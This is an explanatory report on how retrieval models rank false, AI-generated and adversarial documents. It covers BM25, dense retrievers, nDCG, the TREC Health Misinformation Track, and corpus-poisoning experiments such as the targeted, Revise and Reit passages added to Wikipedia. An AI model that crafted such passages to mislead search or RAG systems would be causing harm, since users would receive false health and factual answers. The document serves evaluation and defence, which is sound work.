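# Testing whether retrieval models rank AI-generated and adversarial misinformation above correct documents

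## Retrieval models, test collections and the difference between relevant and true

Information retrieval is the branch of computer science behind search. Given a query and a large collection of text (the corpus), a retrieval system returns the documents most likely to be useful, best first. A retrieval model orders the documents by giving each one a relevance score for the query and sorting by that score. Web search engines depend on retrieval models, as do chatbots and research agents that look things up before answering.

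Almost anyone can publish a web page, language models can write thousands of them, and some of these pages are false. Researchers therefore test how adding false documents to a corpus changes the ranking. The results are easy to misread without knowing that a relevance score does not measure whether a document is true.

### How a retrieval model scores a document

*A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes the two-stage design of nearly all large systems. A fast model scans the whole corpus, which may hold billions of documents, and keeps a pool of a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower and more accurate model, the reranker, then reorders only that pool. The reranker cannot recover a document that the first stage missed, so false documents can do harm either by crowding a correct document out of the pool or by outranking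 it within the pool.

BM25, a formula from the 1990s that is still a standard first stage, matches words. For every query word that occurs in a document, it adds

IDF × f (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ (1 − b + b × length / average length))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and IDF (inverse document frequency) is large for words that few documents contain. The constant k₁, usually between 1.2 and 2.0, limits how much repeating a word raises the score, and b, usually between 0.5 and 0.8, sets the penalty for long documents. For the query "can antibiotics cure colds", the false document "Antibiotics cure colds, because bacteria cause them" scores slightly higher than the true document "Antibiotics cannot cure colds, because viruses cause them". Both contain "antibiotics", "cure" and "colds" once, but the false one is a word shorter.

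BM25 also misses good pages that use different words from the query. Dense retrievers are meant to fix this. A neural network turns the query and each document into vectors of the same length, which are lists of numbers known as embeddings. The score is the similarity of the two vectors, usually their dot product or the cosine of the angle between them. Because the document vectors do not depend on the query, the system can compute and store them in advance, then look only for the nearest ones at search time. Training on examples raises the similarity between a query and a document marked relevant to it, and lowers the similarity between that query and other documents. This training does not reward correctness, and two sentences that make opposite claims about the same subject share nearly all the features it does reward.

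The usual reranker is a cross-encoder, a network that reads the query and one document as a single text, so that every word in the query can interact with every word in the document. This requires a full pass through the network for each pair, which is why reranking comes second. Some newer systems instead have a large language model reorder a list of candidates. These rerankers pick up more detail, but they still look for what fits the query.

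Older retrieval models often miss negation. *NevIR* (Weller and colleagues, 2023) tested this with pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, with one query to suit each document. A model gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, so random ordering scores 25%. Cross-encoders scored slightly higher, while every other type, including dense retrievers and word matching, scored lower. Scores can fall below random because a model whose ranking is unaffected by the word "not" puts the same document first for both queries and gets no credit. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work with newer models and found that language models that reorder a whole list did clearly better, though still worse than people. The ones tested, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, are old by now, and current ones may well match people.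 But even perfect handling of "not" would only establish which claim a document makes, not whether the claim is correct.

Retrieval scores may reflect truth slightly, by accident, because the networks inside retrieval models have absorbed many facts from their training text. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) wrote pairs of passages that were identical except that one gave the recorded answer to a factual question and the other gave an alternative of the same type. They also measured how strongly the network behind each retriever predicted the recorded answer without a passage. In all eight dense retrievers, the passage with the recorded answer tended to have a larger score advantage when the network predicted that answer more strongly (correlations of 0.21 to 0.52).

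Their second experiment suggests that the score rises because an answer is familiar, not because it is true. They compared a passage that named the expected answer but stated the wrong relation with one that stated the right relation but named the alternative answer. The correlation shrank but stayed positive, at 0.13 to 0.30. A familiar answer may be out of date or a popular myth. The passages were template sentences with one-token answers, chosen from cases where the network already favoured the recorded answer, so the size of the effect on real pages is unknown. *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, a survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), cites an older finding by MacAvaney and colleagues that some models favour factually correct text. It would be rash to rely on either tendency to filter out misinformation.

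### What a test collection contains

To measure a retrieval model, researchers need a test collection, which consists of a corpus, a set of queries, and relevance judgments, which are labels recording which documents are useful answers to each query. SciFact, a small collection about scientific claims, has 5,183 documents, 300 test queries and 339 positive judgments, according to *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026). That leaves more than 1.5 million query-document pairs with no positive label.

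SciFact is one of the 18 datasets in BEIR, a benchmark that Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) assembled to test retrieval models on subjects they were not trained on. Many retrieval models are trained on MS MARCO, a far larger dataset from Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) at Microsoft, which contains about a million questions from Bing users and 8.8 million web passages.

A relevance judgment is an opinion about usefulness. Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2020) explain in *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* that it normally concerns topical relevance, or "aboutness", meaning whether the subject of the text matches what the searcher wants to know. Assessors often disagree, and the overlap between two people's judgments is commonly cited as 60%. Even so, a model that beats another under one assessor's labels will usually beat it under another assessor's, although both models' scores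 change.

In MS MARCO, a passage counts as relevant if a human editor used it to write an answer. Editors had to draw their answers only from the passages in front of them. This process did not involve checking facts, so a passage that confidently stated something false could be labeled relevant. Editors also did not have to mark every useful passage, so some good ones have no label.

Missing labels matter a great deal when researchers add documents to a corpus. The standard evaluation software treats a document without a judgment as not relevant, so an added false document receives no credit, just like an irrelevant one. An added true document also receives no credit unless the researchers extend the judgments to cover it. The health track of the TREC evaluations is an exception in that it treats a false page as worse than an irrelevant one.

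### Recall, average precision and nDCG

Recall@k is the share of all relevant documents that appear in the top k results. It ignores order within those k places.

Average precision takes the order of results into account. Precision at a given rank is the share of results down to that rank that are relevant. Average precision is the sum of the precisions at each rank where a relevant document appears, divided by the total number of relevant documents. With two relevant documents, at ranks 1 and 4, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75.

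The most common measure in this field is nDCG@k, normalised discounted cumulative gain. Thakur and colleagues chose it for BEIR, with k = 10, because it works both with yes-or-no judgments and with graded ones. Each document in the top k contributes

(2^rel − 1) / log₂(rank + 1)

where rel is its relevance grade, 0 for a document that is not relevant. The sum is the discounted cumulative gain. Dividing it by the sum for the best possible ordering gives a number between 0 and 1. If a query has one relevant document, of grade 1, the best possible sum is 1, and nDCG is simply 1 / log₂(rank + 1). At rank 1 that is 1 / log₂ 2 = 1.0. At rank 2 it is 1 / log₂ 3 = 0.631, and at rank 3 it is 1 / log₂ 4 = 0.5.

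| Rank of the only relevant document | Recall@10 | Average precision | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.631 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.289 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.091 | 0 |

A single false document that pushes the correct one from first to second place lowers that query's nDCG@10 by 0.369 and leaves recall@10 unchanged. Published figures are averages over all queries, which makes the drop look smaller. If every query starts at 1.0 and this happens to one in ten, the average falls only to 0.963.

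### False, AI-generated and adversarial

Researchers in this area often conflate three properties of a document. A document is false if it contradicts the established answer. It is AI-generated if a language model wrote it. It is adversarial if someone wrote or altered it so that a retrieval model would rank it highly. A document can have any one of these properties without the others.

| Content | Author | Adversarial? | Example |
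|---|---|---|---|
| True | Human | No | A doctor's page explaining that antibiotics do not work on the viruses behind colds |
| True | AI | No | A clinic's leaflet on the same point, drafted by a language model |
| False | Human | No | A forum post by someone who got better while taking antibiotics and credits the pills |
| False | AI | No | A chatbot's article that gets the fact wrong by accident |
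| False | Human | Yes | A pill seller's page, stuffed with popular search phrases |
| False | AI | Yes | An article generated to argue for antibiotics and to outrank medical sites |
| True | Either | Yes | A hospital's correct page, reworded to climb the results |

The case in the last row occurs in practice, because much of the search engine optimisation industry promotes accurate pages. In Liu and colleagues' formal account of an attack, the attacker tries to raise a document's rank while keeping its meaning close to the original, whether or not the document is true. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, instead include falsehood in their definition: an adversarial document looks credible, misleads, and aims to disrupt retrieval. Two papers that report on "adversarial documents" may therefore have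 tested different things.

Results are hard to interpret when a test collection doesn't separate the effect of AI authorship from the effect of falsehood. The collection that Amirshahi and colleagues used has true human pages, false human pages and false AI pages, but no true AI pages. They gave a language model one page at a time and found that false AI pages generally misled it more than false human pages when the AI had invented the page from scratch. This could be due to something in AI prose or to the instructions, which called for a persuasive falsehood, and without true AI pages there is no good way to tell. Their absence is a bigger problem in a ranking test, because some retrieval models score AI text above human text with the same meaning (source bias), so a false AI page could outrank a true human page on style alone.

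### When the ranking gets worse and the answer does not

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retrieval model finds the top few documents for a question, and a language model writes an answer using them as context. Many studies of misinformation measure only the final answer. This is reasonable because the answer is what the user sees, but it is a poor guide to how the retrieval model ranked the documents.

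One reason is that the language model may already know the answer. When Amirshahi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, no documents, it took the correct side on 88.9% of a set of 27 health questions. Another reason is that the model can weigh several documents against each other. GPT-4.1's answers were nearly always correct when its context held eight helpful passages and two false ones, but nearly always wrong when it held two helpful passages and eight false ones of the worst kind.

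The order of the pages had little effect. In a further experiment, the model got one correct page and one false page that an AI had written from scratch. Answers to questions phrased in line with the truth were correct 39.1% of the time with the correct page first and 45.0% with the false page first. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be noise. Scored as a ranking, putting the false page first lowers nDCG from 1.0 to 0.631, yet the answers got no worse. The experiment used preselected documents, so it did not test a retrieval model. A person skimming a results page with the false page first may read only that page.

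### What "robust" means

Liu and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "robust" in retrieval research. A model can be robust because it performs about equally well on every query of a familiar kind, with no very poor results hidden by the average. It can be robust to novelty, which means it keeps working on subjects, documents or phrasings unlike its training data. It can also be robust to attack, which they define as its score changing by no more than a chosen threshold when someone adds adversarial documents to the original test set.

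Misinformation tests use a sense of robustness close to the third. They measure how the ranking changes when false documents, adversarial or not, are added to the corpus while the model, queries, authentic documents, judgments and cutoff k stay fixed. If nDCG@10 falls from 0.70 to 0.55, the loss is 0.15. Whether that is tolerable depends on the use. A small loss doesn't show that a model is good, because a model that scores 0.20 both before and after is perfectly robust by this measure but nearly useless.

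Experimenters have to report how many documents they added. Liu and colleagues report that attack studies generally add no more than 10% of the original number, which for SciFact would mean at most 518 documents. Experimenters should also expect some loss whatever the added documents contain. A dense retriever scores each document independently, so new documents without relevance labels can push a correct one down the list but never up, and nDCG can only fall or stay the same. To attribute the loss to falsehood, an experimenter needs a second run with the same number of true documents in place of the false ones.

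## Health pages judged by people: the TREC Health Misinformation Track

From 2019 to 2022, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation series run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested how search handles health misinformation. It used existing pages rather than false ones written for the test. Research groups received the same corpus and questions and submitted ranked lists of pages, which TREC calls runs. NIST's assessors then read and judged pages from near the top of those lists.

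The track's corpus was a crawl of news sites in 2020 and an uncleaned version of C4 in 2021 and 2022. The uncleaned version contains the text of more than a billion English web pages crawled in April 2019. Google trained its T5 language model on C4, and several of the rerankers in the track are built on T5.

### Topics and stances

Every topic asks whether a treatment works for a health problem. One of the 2021 topics has the query "put ice on a burn" and the question "Should I apply ice to a burn?" The organisers looked up the answer in a source they considered credible, recorded the link, and labelled the treatment "helpful" or "unhelpful", which the track calls the topic's stance. Ice on a burn is labelled unhelpful, while dexamethasone for croup, a throat infection in children, is labelled helpful. Clarke, Maistro and Smucker report in *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation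 Track* that the year's 50 topics included 25 of each stance, so a system could not do well just by favouring sceptical pages.

A topic's stance is only as reliable as its source. In 2022 one topic was whether WD-40, a spray lubricant, helps arthritis, and the evidence for "no" was a page on the brand's own website. That answer is surely right, but the method assumes for every topic that one page can settle a yes-or-no medical question.

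Participants could submit automatic or manual runs. An automatic run could use only the query or the question. A run that used anything else, including the stance, counted as manual, even if a computer did all the ranking. This distinction is important for interpreting the results because the best 2021 runs had the correct answer in advance.

### Three judgments and one scale

The 2021 assessors made up to three judgments about each page:

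- Usefulness: would the page help someone answer the question? (not useful, useful, very useful)
- Supportiveness: does it encourage the treatment, discourage it, or neither?
- Credibility: how trustworthy does the source look? (low, good, excellent)

Assessors judged the second and third criteria only for pages that were at least useful, and they were told not to consult the stance. For example, an assessor recorded that a page recommended ice for burns, and the organisers later labelled the page incorrect because the stance was "unhelpful". An assessor's mistaken belief about burns therefore should not affect the label. If medical advice changed, the organisers could reverse the stance and recompute the labels without anyone rereading the pages.

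This only works if assessors judge usefulness separately from correctness. TREC (2022) told assessors in the following year's instructions that two pages with opposite answers could both be very useful. Halfway through the work, it reminded them that a page advising people to inject bleach could still be credible if it cited studies and was clearly written.

The organisers then combined the 2021 labels into a single order of preference, from 12 for the best pages to −3 for the worst:

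| Page | Excellent credibility | Good credibility | Low or unjudged credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, very useful | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Correct, useful | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Neutral or unjudged stance, very useful | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Neutral or unjudged stance, useful | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Incorrect, useful or very useful | −3 | −2 | −1 |

A page that is not useful gets 0, which puts it above every incorrect page. Someone searching for whether to put ice on a burn loses only a few seconds on an irrelevant page, but may follow the advice on a page that recommends ice. Credibility raises the value of a correct page and lowers the value of an incorrect one, because a falsehood is more likely to persuade when it appears on what looks like a hospital site.

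Some of the ordering is subjective. The organisers favoured credibility over usefulness, so a useful page from an excellent source (11) ranks above a very useful page from a good one (10). A neutral page on treating burns that never mentions ice counts as mildly helpful, although it does not answer the question.

### Why the organisers did not use nDCG

Clarke and colleagues gave two reasons for not using these values as relevance grades in nDCG. The first is that nDCG requires a number for how much each page is worth (its gain), and the scale records only which pages are better than others. With the formula given earlier, a page of grade 12 would have a gain of 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 and a page of grade 11 a gain of 2,047, although nobody judged the first page to be twice as valuable as the second.

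Second, nDCG would ignore the incorrect pages, so a harmful page would be treated the same as a useless one. Keeping the negative grades would hardly help, because this formula would give a page graded −3 a gain of only −0.875, against a total in the thousands.

They instead used compatibility, which compares a system's ranking with an ideal ranking. Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020) define it in *Assessing top-k preferences*. It is based on rank-biased overlap (RBO), a measure of how similar two ranked lists are, which Webber and colleagues introduced in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* (2010).

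To compute RBO, take the top d items of both lists, count how many items they share, and divide by d. This is the agreement at depth d. Then average the agreement over all depths, giving more weight to the shallow ones:

RBO = (1 − p) × sum over d = 1, 2, 3, … of p^(d−1) × (shared items in the top d) / d

The parameter p, which lies between 0 and 1, represents the searcher's patience. A higher p gives more weight to results further down. With p = 0.8, the first three depths have weights of 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128.

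A topic usually has more than one ideal ranking, because pages with the same preference value can go in any order. Compatibility is the RBO between the system's list and the ideal ranking that matches it best. A topic may have millions of ideal rankings, but the best match can be found without trying them all, by putting each group of tied pages in the order the system returned them.

The track computes compatibility twice, once against a helpful ideal ranking and once against a harmful one. The helpful ranking contains the pages with positive values, best first, and the harmful ranking contains those with negative values, worst first. A good system has high helpful compatibility and low harmful compatibility.

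### A worked example

Suppose a topic has four judged pages that matter. A and B are correct and both score 12, C is correct and scores 7, and X is incorrect and scores −3. A system returns them in the order B, X, A, C, and p is 0.8.

The helpful ideal is either A, B, C or B, A, C. The second matches better because the system also put B first. At depth 1 both lists contain B, so agreement is 1. At depth 2 the ideal has B and A while the system has B and X, so agreement is 1/2. At depth 3 it is 2/3 and at depth 4 it is 3/4. No helpful pages remain after that, so agreement falls to 3/5, 3/6 and so on. The weighted total is 0.604.

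The harmful ideal is just X. Agreement is 0 at depth 1, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, for a total of 0.202. Other rankings of the same pages give these scores:

| Ranking | Helpful compatibility | Harmful compatibility |
|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, X | 0.727 | 0.080 |
| B, X, A, C | 0.604 | 0.202 |
| X, B, A, C | 0.404 | 0.402 |
| B, a useless page, A, C | 0.604 | 0 |

The second and fourth rankings have the same helpful score, and nDCG computed on the correct pages would also be the same for both. Only their harmful scores differ, because one of them puts a dangerous page in second place.

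Neither score can reach 1 in this example. A perfect ranking gets a helpful score of 0.727, because the score is defined over an endless list and there are only three helpful pages. With a single harmful page, the harmful score is at most 0.402. The helpful score minus the harmful score, which became the track's main measure in 2022, is therefore reasonable for comparing systems on the same topics but hard to interpret on its own. A harmful score of 0 doesn't by itself show that a system is good, since a system that returns nothing relevant also gets 0.

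With ordinary relevance labels, compatibility ranks systems in nearly the same order as nDCG. Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker scored 42 runs from another TREC track with both measures and found rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.96. The health track therefore benefits mostly from scoring harm separately, and less from the new formula.

### What happened in 2021

Seven groups submitted runs in 2021. These are some of the scores, averaged over topics:

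| Run | Used the stance? | Helpful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 on the short query (baseline) | No | 0.122 | 0.144 |
| BM25 on the full question | No | 0.130 | 0.123 |
| BM25 over a curated set of credible pages | No | 0.164 | 0.123 |
| mt5, a T5 reranker for medical text | No | 0.195 | 0.153 |
| People searching for correct pages | Yes | 0.264 | 0.055 |
| mt5_r | Yes | 0.267 | 0.093 |
| vera_mt5_0.5 | Yes | 0.297 | 0.038 |

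The BM25 baseline matched incorrect advice slightly better than correct advice. The mt5 reranker was much better at finding helpful pages, but its harmful compatibility was also higher. The fairer comparison for mt5 is with the same group's BM25 run, because both used the full question. Harmful compatibility rose from 0.123 in that run to 0.153 with mt5. The increase over the baseline was only 0.009, which a few topics could account for.

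This is expected of a model trained on relevance, which moves up pages that recommend ice for burns along with pages that advise against it. The reranker still improved the balance between the two, since helpful compatibility rose more than twice as much as harmful compatibility.

The vera_mt5_0.5 run reduced harm to about a quarter of the baseline's, but it was given the answers to the questions. The team reworded each question by hand to agree with its answer, so a question about ice on burns might become a statement that ice should not go on burns. The T5 reranker then ranked pages by how well they matched the statement, and another model, Vera, promoted pages that agreed with the answer. The mt5_r run appears to have used the rewording without Vera. If so, rewording and Vera each contributed a good part of the gain.

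vera_mt5_0.5 beat people who had the same answers and searched interactively for correct pages, although the people lost some points because they did not order their pages by credibility. The result is impressive, but it shows only that a system given the correct answers can find pages that agree with them. An ordinary search engine would have to determine the answers first.

### What happened in 2022

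The next step was to have a language model supply the answer. According to Clarke, Maistro and colleagues, in *Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track*, the best run of 2022 was fully automatic and scored 0.350 for helpful and 0.089 for harmful compatibility. The group's own description, in NIST's *Runs*, says that it gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, the previous year's topics and stances as examples and used it to predict whether the answer to each question was yes or no. The group combined this with a prediction Vera made from retrieved pages. GPT-3 then reworded the question to fit the predicted answer, and the T5 reranker and Vera ranked the pages as before.

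GPT-3 alone answered 86% of the 50 questions correctly. A person who pasted each question into Google and took 28 seconds on average to decide got 84% right. Current language models very likely do better on questions like these, but they would be less helpful for a treatment that became popular last week or one for which the evidence recently changed.

The 0.350 is not directly comparable with the 0.297 from 2021 because the topics were different and the assessors followed new rules. In 2022 a page had to address every part of the question to count as useful, credibility became part of being "very useful", and assessors compared the best correct pages in pairs to find a top ten. The helpful score for BM25 on the short query rose from 0.122 to 0.169, even though the method had not changed.

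Five runs with "neg" in their names are at the bottom of the 2022 table, with higher harmful than helpful compatibility. The one with the highest harmful score had 0.299 for harmful and 0.152 for helpful. The group deliberately inverted GPT-3's predictions to make these runs favor the wrong answer, but a reader without the run descriptions could mistake the scores for a failure of neural search.

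The neg runs show what happens when the best automatic system, which depends on its predicted answer, predicts the wrong one. They also provide a comparison for ordinary reranking. Using the same T5 method, reranking with the original question had a harmful score of 0.189, well over half of what the group reached by seeking out incorrect pages.

They also show how little a usefulness score reveals about harm. NIST's *Health Misinformation Track results* include nDCG for usefulness, which gives credit to any useful page whether or not it is correct:

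| 2022 run | What the reranker looked for | nDCG for usefulness | Incorrect pages in the top ten | Harmful compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hm22_ref.mt5 | The predicted answer | 0.749 | 12% | 0.126 |
| hm22.mdt5 | The original question | 0.746 | 21% | 0.189 |
| hm22_ref_neg.mdt5 | The opposite of the predicted answer | 0.731 | 28% | 0.245 |

The first run used a slightly different T5 reranker from the other two. According to NIST data, the second and third runs used the same reranker on different wordings. Asking for the wrong answer lowered nDCG by only 0.014 but raised the number of incorrect pages in the top ten from about two to nearly three.

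In 2020, the more harmful of two runs also scored higher on usefulness, even though no one had inverted anything. In NIST's *Results* for that year, h2oloo.m4 scored 0.660 on nDCG for usefulness, while h2oloo.m8, from the same group, scored 0.602. The harmful compatibility of h2oloo.m4 was also higher, at 0.120 compared with 0.016.

### What the judgments leave out

The test was limited in size because people had to read the pages. In 2021, assessors had time for only 35 of the 50 topics, even though the judging pool (the pages TREC collects from many systems for assessors to judge) included only the top 20 results from each contributing run. The organisers then dropped three topics for which the assessors had found no harmful pages, leaving 32. In 2022, they dropped eight of the 45 judged topics, leaving 37.

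Dropping those topics is sensible if the aim is to compare how systems handle harmful pages, since systems cannot differ in this on a topic that has none. But the averages then cover only questions on which misinformation is known to exist, so they probably overstate how much harm a person would meet across health questions in general.

Shallow judging can have the opposite effect and make a system look safer than it is. Compatibility treats an unjudged page as neither helpful nor harmful, so a false page that no assessor read adds nothing to the harmful score. This is a small problem for the runs that supplied the judged pages, but a larger one for a new system tested on the old labels, because it may find false pages that the older systems missed. AI-written pages that later researchers have added to these topics are also unjudged, so they need their own labels.

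The April 2019 crawl predates GPT-3 by a year and ChatGPT by more than three, so people wrote nearly all the misinformation in it. The track's results therefore don't measure source bias or show what happens when false pages become easy to produce.

The share of false pages in the corpus is also unknown. The number of incorrect pages about ice and burns depended on what the web contained in 2019, and nobody counted them among the corpus's billion pages. The 12% to 28% in the table above is the share of incorrect pages among the top ten results, which depends on the ranking. According to NIST, the 2020 track included a separate task of finding all the misinformation in its news corpus, but even a full count would measure the share without varying it. The track therefore cannot show how much worse a ranking would get if the number of false pages doubled.

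### Found and manufactured misinformation

A more recent benchmark, RAGuard, also uses misinformation that people had already written. Its documents come from Reddit discussions, and its task is fact-checking, with politics as the motivating case. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025), which introduced RAGuard, classifies the evidence for a claim as supporting, misleading or unrelated. The language models it tested did worse with potentially misleading documents than with no documents, while human annotators consistently did better.

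A Reddit post can be "misleading" without being "incorrect" in the TREC sense, because it can contain only true statements and still lead a reader to the wrong verdict by leaving something out. The paper gives such selective framing as one of its reasons for studying politics. Including these posts is a strength, because much misinformation works this way and a check of individual facts would miss it.

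A drawback of RAGuard is that someone has to decide what verdict a reader would reach after seeing a post, and readers differ. If the labeller is a language model, a post is labelled "misleading" partly because it misled that model, so it's less surprising when it misleads similar models. TREC's supportiveness label has a milder version of this problem, because assessors only judge whether a page favours a particular treatment, which is easier to agree on than what conclusion a political argument leads to. RAGuard's main result is also about the models' answers, not how a retrieval model would have ranked the posts.

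The paper argues that tests with synthetic noise overestimate how well retrieval-augmented systems perform. This may be true, and found documents do vary in ways that are hard to fake. For example, a forum anecdote, a supplement shop and an outdated news story are wrong in different ways. But a weaker result on found documents does not by itself prove that realism is the cause, because the topics, labels and mixture of documents also change.

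Using real web pages also makes it hard to tell what a system is responding to, because false health pages often differ from true ones in layout, length and the kind of site they appear on. In 2021, the BM25 run restricted to credible pages reduced harmful compatibility from the baseline's 0.144 to 0.123 without any information about which treatments work. This restriction can filter out supplement shops, but not false claims on respected sites. Testing whether a model responds to the facts requires pairs of documents that match in everything else, and such pairs are rare on the web.

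## A few false passages in a very large corpus: from question answering to research agents

Matched pairs of true and false documents are rare on the web, so researchers make their own. They usually start with a corpus assumed to be accurate, such as Wikipedia. They write one or a few false passages for each test question, add them to the corpus and ask the same questions again. The false passages often make up 1% of the corpus or less, yet they can halve the number of correct answers.

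### Counting false passages in the top results

Pan, Kan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation*, ran one of the first such tests. Their corpus was a million Wikipedia paragraphs, including those used for the questions in SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension dataset. Crowd workers rewrote 2,023 of those paragraphs to contradict the originals but still look realistic. In a passage about Nikola Tesla's working hours, for example, they changed "every day" to "every day but Sunday". The team also made false passages automatically by blanking out names or phrases and having BART, an early language model, fill the gaps with different text. In the "targeted" version, they blanked out exactly the words that answered a test question.

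For each question, a retriever found the top five passages, and a second model, the reader, extracted an answer from them. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of questions for which the extracted answer matches an accepted answer word for word. Recall (R@k) here is the percentage of questions with the true passage in the top k.

F@k is almost certainly the percentage of questions with at least one misleading passage in the top k, where a passage is misleading if it contains a made-up answer to the question. Pan and colleagues instead describe it as the percentage of misleading passages among the top k. But the crowd workers wrote only one false version of each paragraph, which could fill only one of the top five places. By that description F@5 could be at most 20%, and the reported figure is 44.6%.

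| False passages added | Retriever | R@1 | R@5 | F@1 | F@5 | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | BM25 | 57.5 | 76.0 | – | – | 62.3 |
| None | ColBERT | 59.3 | 80.4 | – | – | 67.5 |
| 2,023 by crowd workers | BM25 | 47.2 | 74.2 | 7.1 | 44.6 | 58.2 |
| 2,023 by crowd workers | ColBERT | 42.0 | 75.9 | 11.1 | 43.7 | 59.0 |
| About 40,000, untargeted | BM25 | 25.7 | 45.6 | 26.5 | 53.5 | 48.1 |
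| About 40,000, untargeted | ColBERT | 23.0 | 42.7 | 23.8 | 55.1 | 45.5 |
| 10,101, targeted | BM25 | 15.0 | 45.7 | 46.6 | 72.9 | 29.5 |
| 10,101, targeted | ColBERT | 16.9 | 40.1 | 47.3 | 74.6 | 28.9 |

The targeted passages were about 1% of the corpus and the untargeted ones about 4%, but the targeted ones lowered exact match 2.3 times as much with BM25 and about 1.75 times as much with ColBERT.

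F@k probably understates how much the ranking worsens. With the crowd workers' passages, ColBERT's R@1 fell by 17 points, but F@1 was only 11. This is probably because some rewrites changed a detail other than the answer, so they pushed the original out of first place without containing a wrong answer.

### Why ColBERT lost more than BM25

ColBERT is a dense retriever that stores a vector for each word instead of one for the whole passage. It beat BM25 on the clean corpus but lost a larger share of its correct answers on every polluted one. The crowd workers' passages reduced exact match by 13% of its original value with ColBERT and 7% with BM25. The targeted passages reduced it by 57% with ColBERT and 53% with BM25.

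Pan and colleagues suggest that a more accurate retriever finds more passages that look relevant, which is a disadvantage when some of them are false. This fits how they trained ColBERT, which learned to distinguish each SQuAD question's correct passage from a random one. Like other dense retrievers, it was not trained to judge whether a passage was true, so whatever it learned about finding the original would also help it find a near copy with one fact changed.

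The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. ColBERT's F@5 was less than two points above BM25's in the targeted test, and slightly below it with the crowd workers' passages. The systems differed more clearly in how often the true passage stayed in the top five. In the targeted test, R@5 fell by half for ColBERT and by 40% for BM25, although R@1 fell slightly less for ColBERT than for BM25. The two systems also ended up with nearly the same number of correct answers, so the false passages seem to have eliminated ColBERT's advantage rather than made it the worse choice.

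### Four ways to write a false passage

*On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023), by some of the same researchers, used GPT-3.5, which produces much better text than BART. The experiments covered two corpora, one of 21 million Wikipedia passages with 1,500 questions and one of 3.3 million news passages with 1,534 questions about COVID-19. GPT-3.5 wrote one document per question, and the researchers split each document into 100-word passages. This added between 1,700 and 4,500 passages, depending on the setting.

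The four settings differed in the instructions given to GPT-3.5. These are the Wikipedia results with BM25 and with DPR, an early dense retriever. In both cases, the same reader model answered from the top 100 passages.

| Setting | Instruction to GPT-3.5 | Questions with an added passage in the top ten (DPR / BM25) | Exact match (DPR / BM25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | – | 49.7 / 41.2 |
| GenRead | Write a background document that answers the question | 63% / 58% | 47.4 / 39.3 |
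| CtrlGen | Write one that supports a given wrong answer | 50% / 29% | 42.3 / 32.9 |
| Revise | Edit a real passage as little as possible so that it supports the wrong answer | 67% / 73% | 42.8 / 32.4 |
| Reit | Restate the wrong answer in ten different ways | 49% / 97% | 30.5 / 14.6 |

GenRead's passages were wrong only when GPT-3.5 made a mistake, because the prompt did not request false information. Many were presumably right. The third column counts AI-generated passages whether or not they are false, which explains how GenRead's passages reached the top ten for most questions but reduced the number of correct answers only slightly. GenRead did more harm on the COVID-19 questions, where exact match with DPR fell by 15% of its original value, compared with 5% on the Wikipedia questions. GPT-3.5 probably had less information about the news and so generated more false claims.

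With DPR, Revise passages reached the top ten more often than Reit passages, but Reit passages made the system lose nearly three times as many correct answers. Revise would therefore seem the bigger threat if we looked only at retrieval. Reit probably does more damage because its passages repeat the wrong answer, which gives the reader model many chances to extract it. A person would probably find such a passage odd and distrust it.

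### Why a corpus share of 0.01% says little

The Reit setting added about 3,000 false passages to 21 million, or 0.014%. A random sample of ten passages from that corpus would include a false one about once in 700 samples, but BM25 ranked at least one false passage in the top ten for 97% of the questions.

The experimenters wrote the false passages to fit these queries, so a retriever is much more likely to return them than a random draw would be. Adding another 21 million passages about unrelated subjects would halve the share of false passages but hardly change the top ten results.

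The local balance, meaning how many false and how many correct documents compete for the same query, is more informative. The news questions show that the number of correct documents matters. DPR's top 100 contained a passage with the right answer for 83% of the Wikipedia questions but only 58% of the news questions, and the first such passage was at rank 8 on average for Wikipedia and 18 for news. Reit added about two passages per question to both corpora. With DPR, it cut exact match by 39% on Wikipedia and by 50% on news, where there was less correct evidence.

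In RAMDocs, the test set from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), an average question comes with 3.84 documents that support a correct answer, 0.61 that support a wrong one and 1.08 that are irrelevant. That is about six correct documents for each false one. But many of the questions are ambiguous and have several correct answers, so the average correct answer is supported by 1.77 documents, compared with 0.73 for the average wrong one.

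### Changing the balance on purpose

In *MIRAGE*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) added one persuasive false document to a biomedical corpus and raised the number of correct documents from one to five, each giving the same answer in different words. The system retrieved five documents per question, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the answer.

When the false document targeted a single fact, increasing the number of correct documents from one to five lowered the rate of false answers from 78% to 63%. When it had to cover whatever people might ask about a source, the rate fell from 47% to 38%. With five false documents and one correct document, the rates rose to 90% and 54%, respectively.

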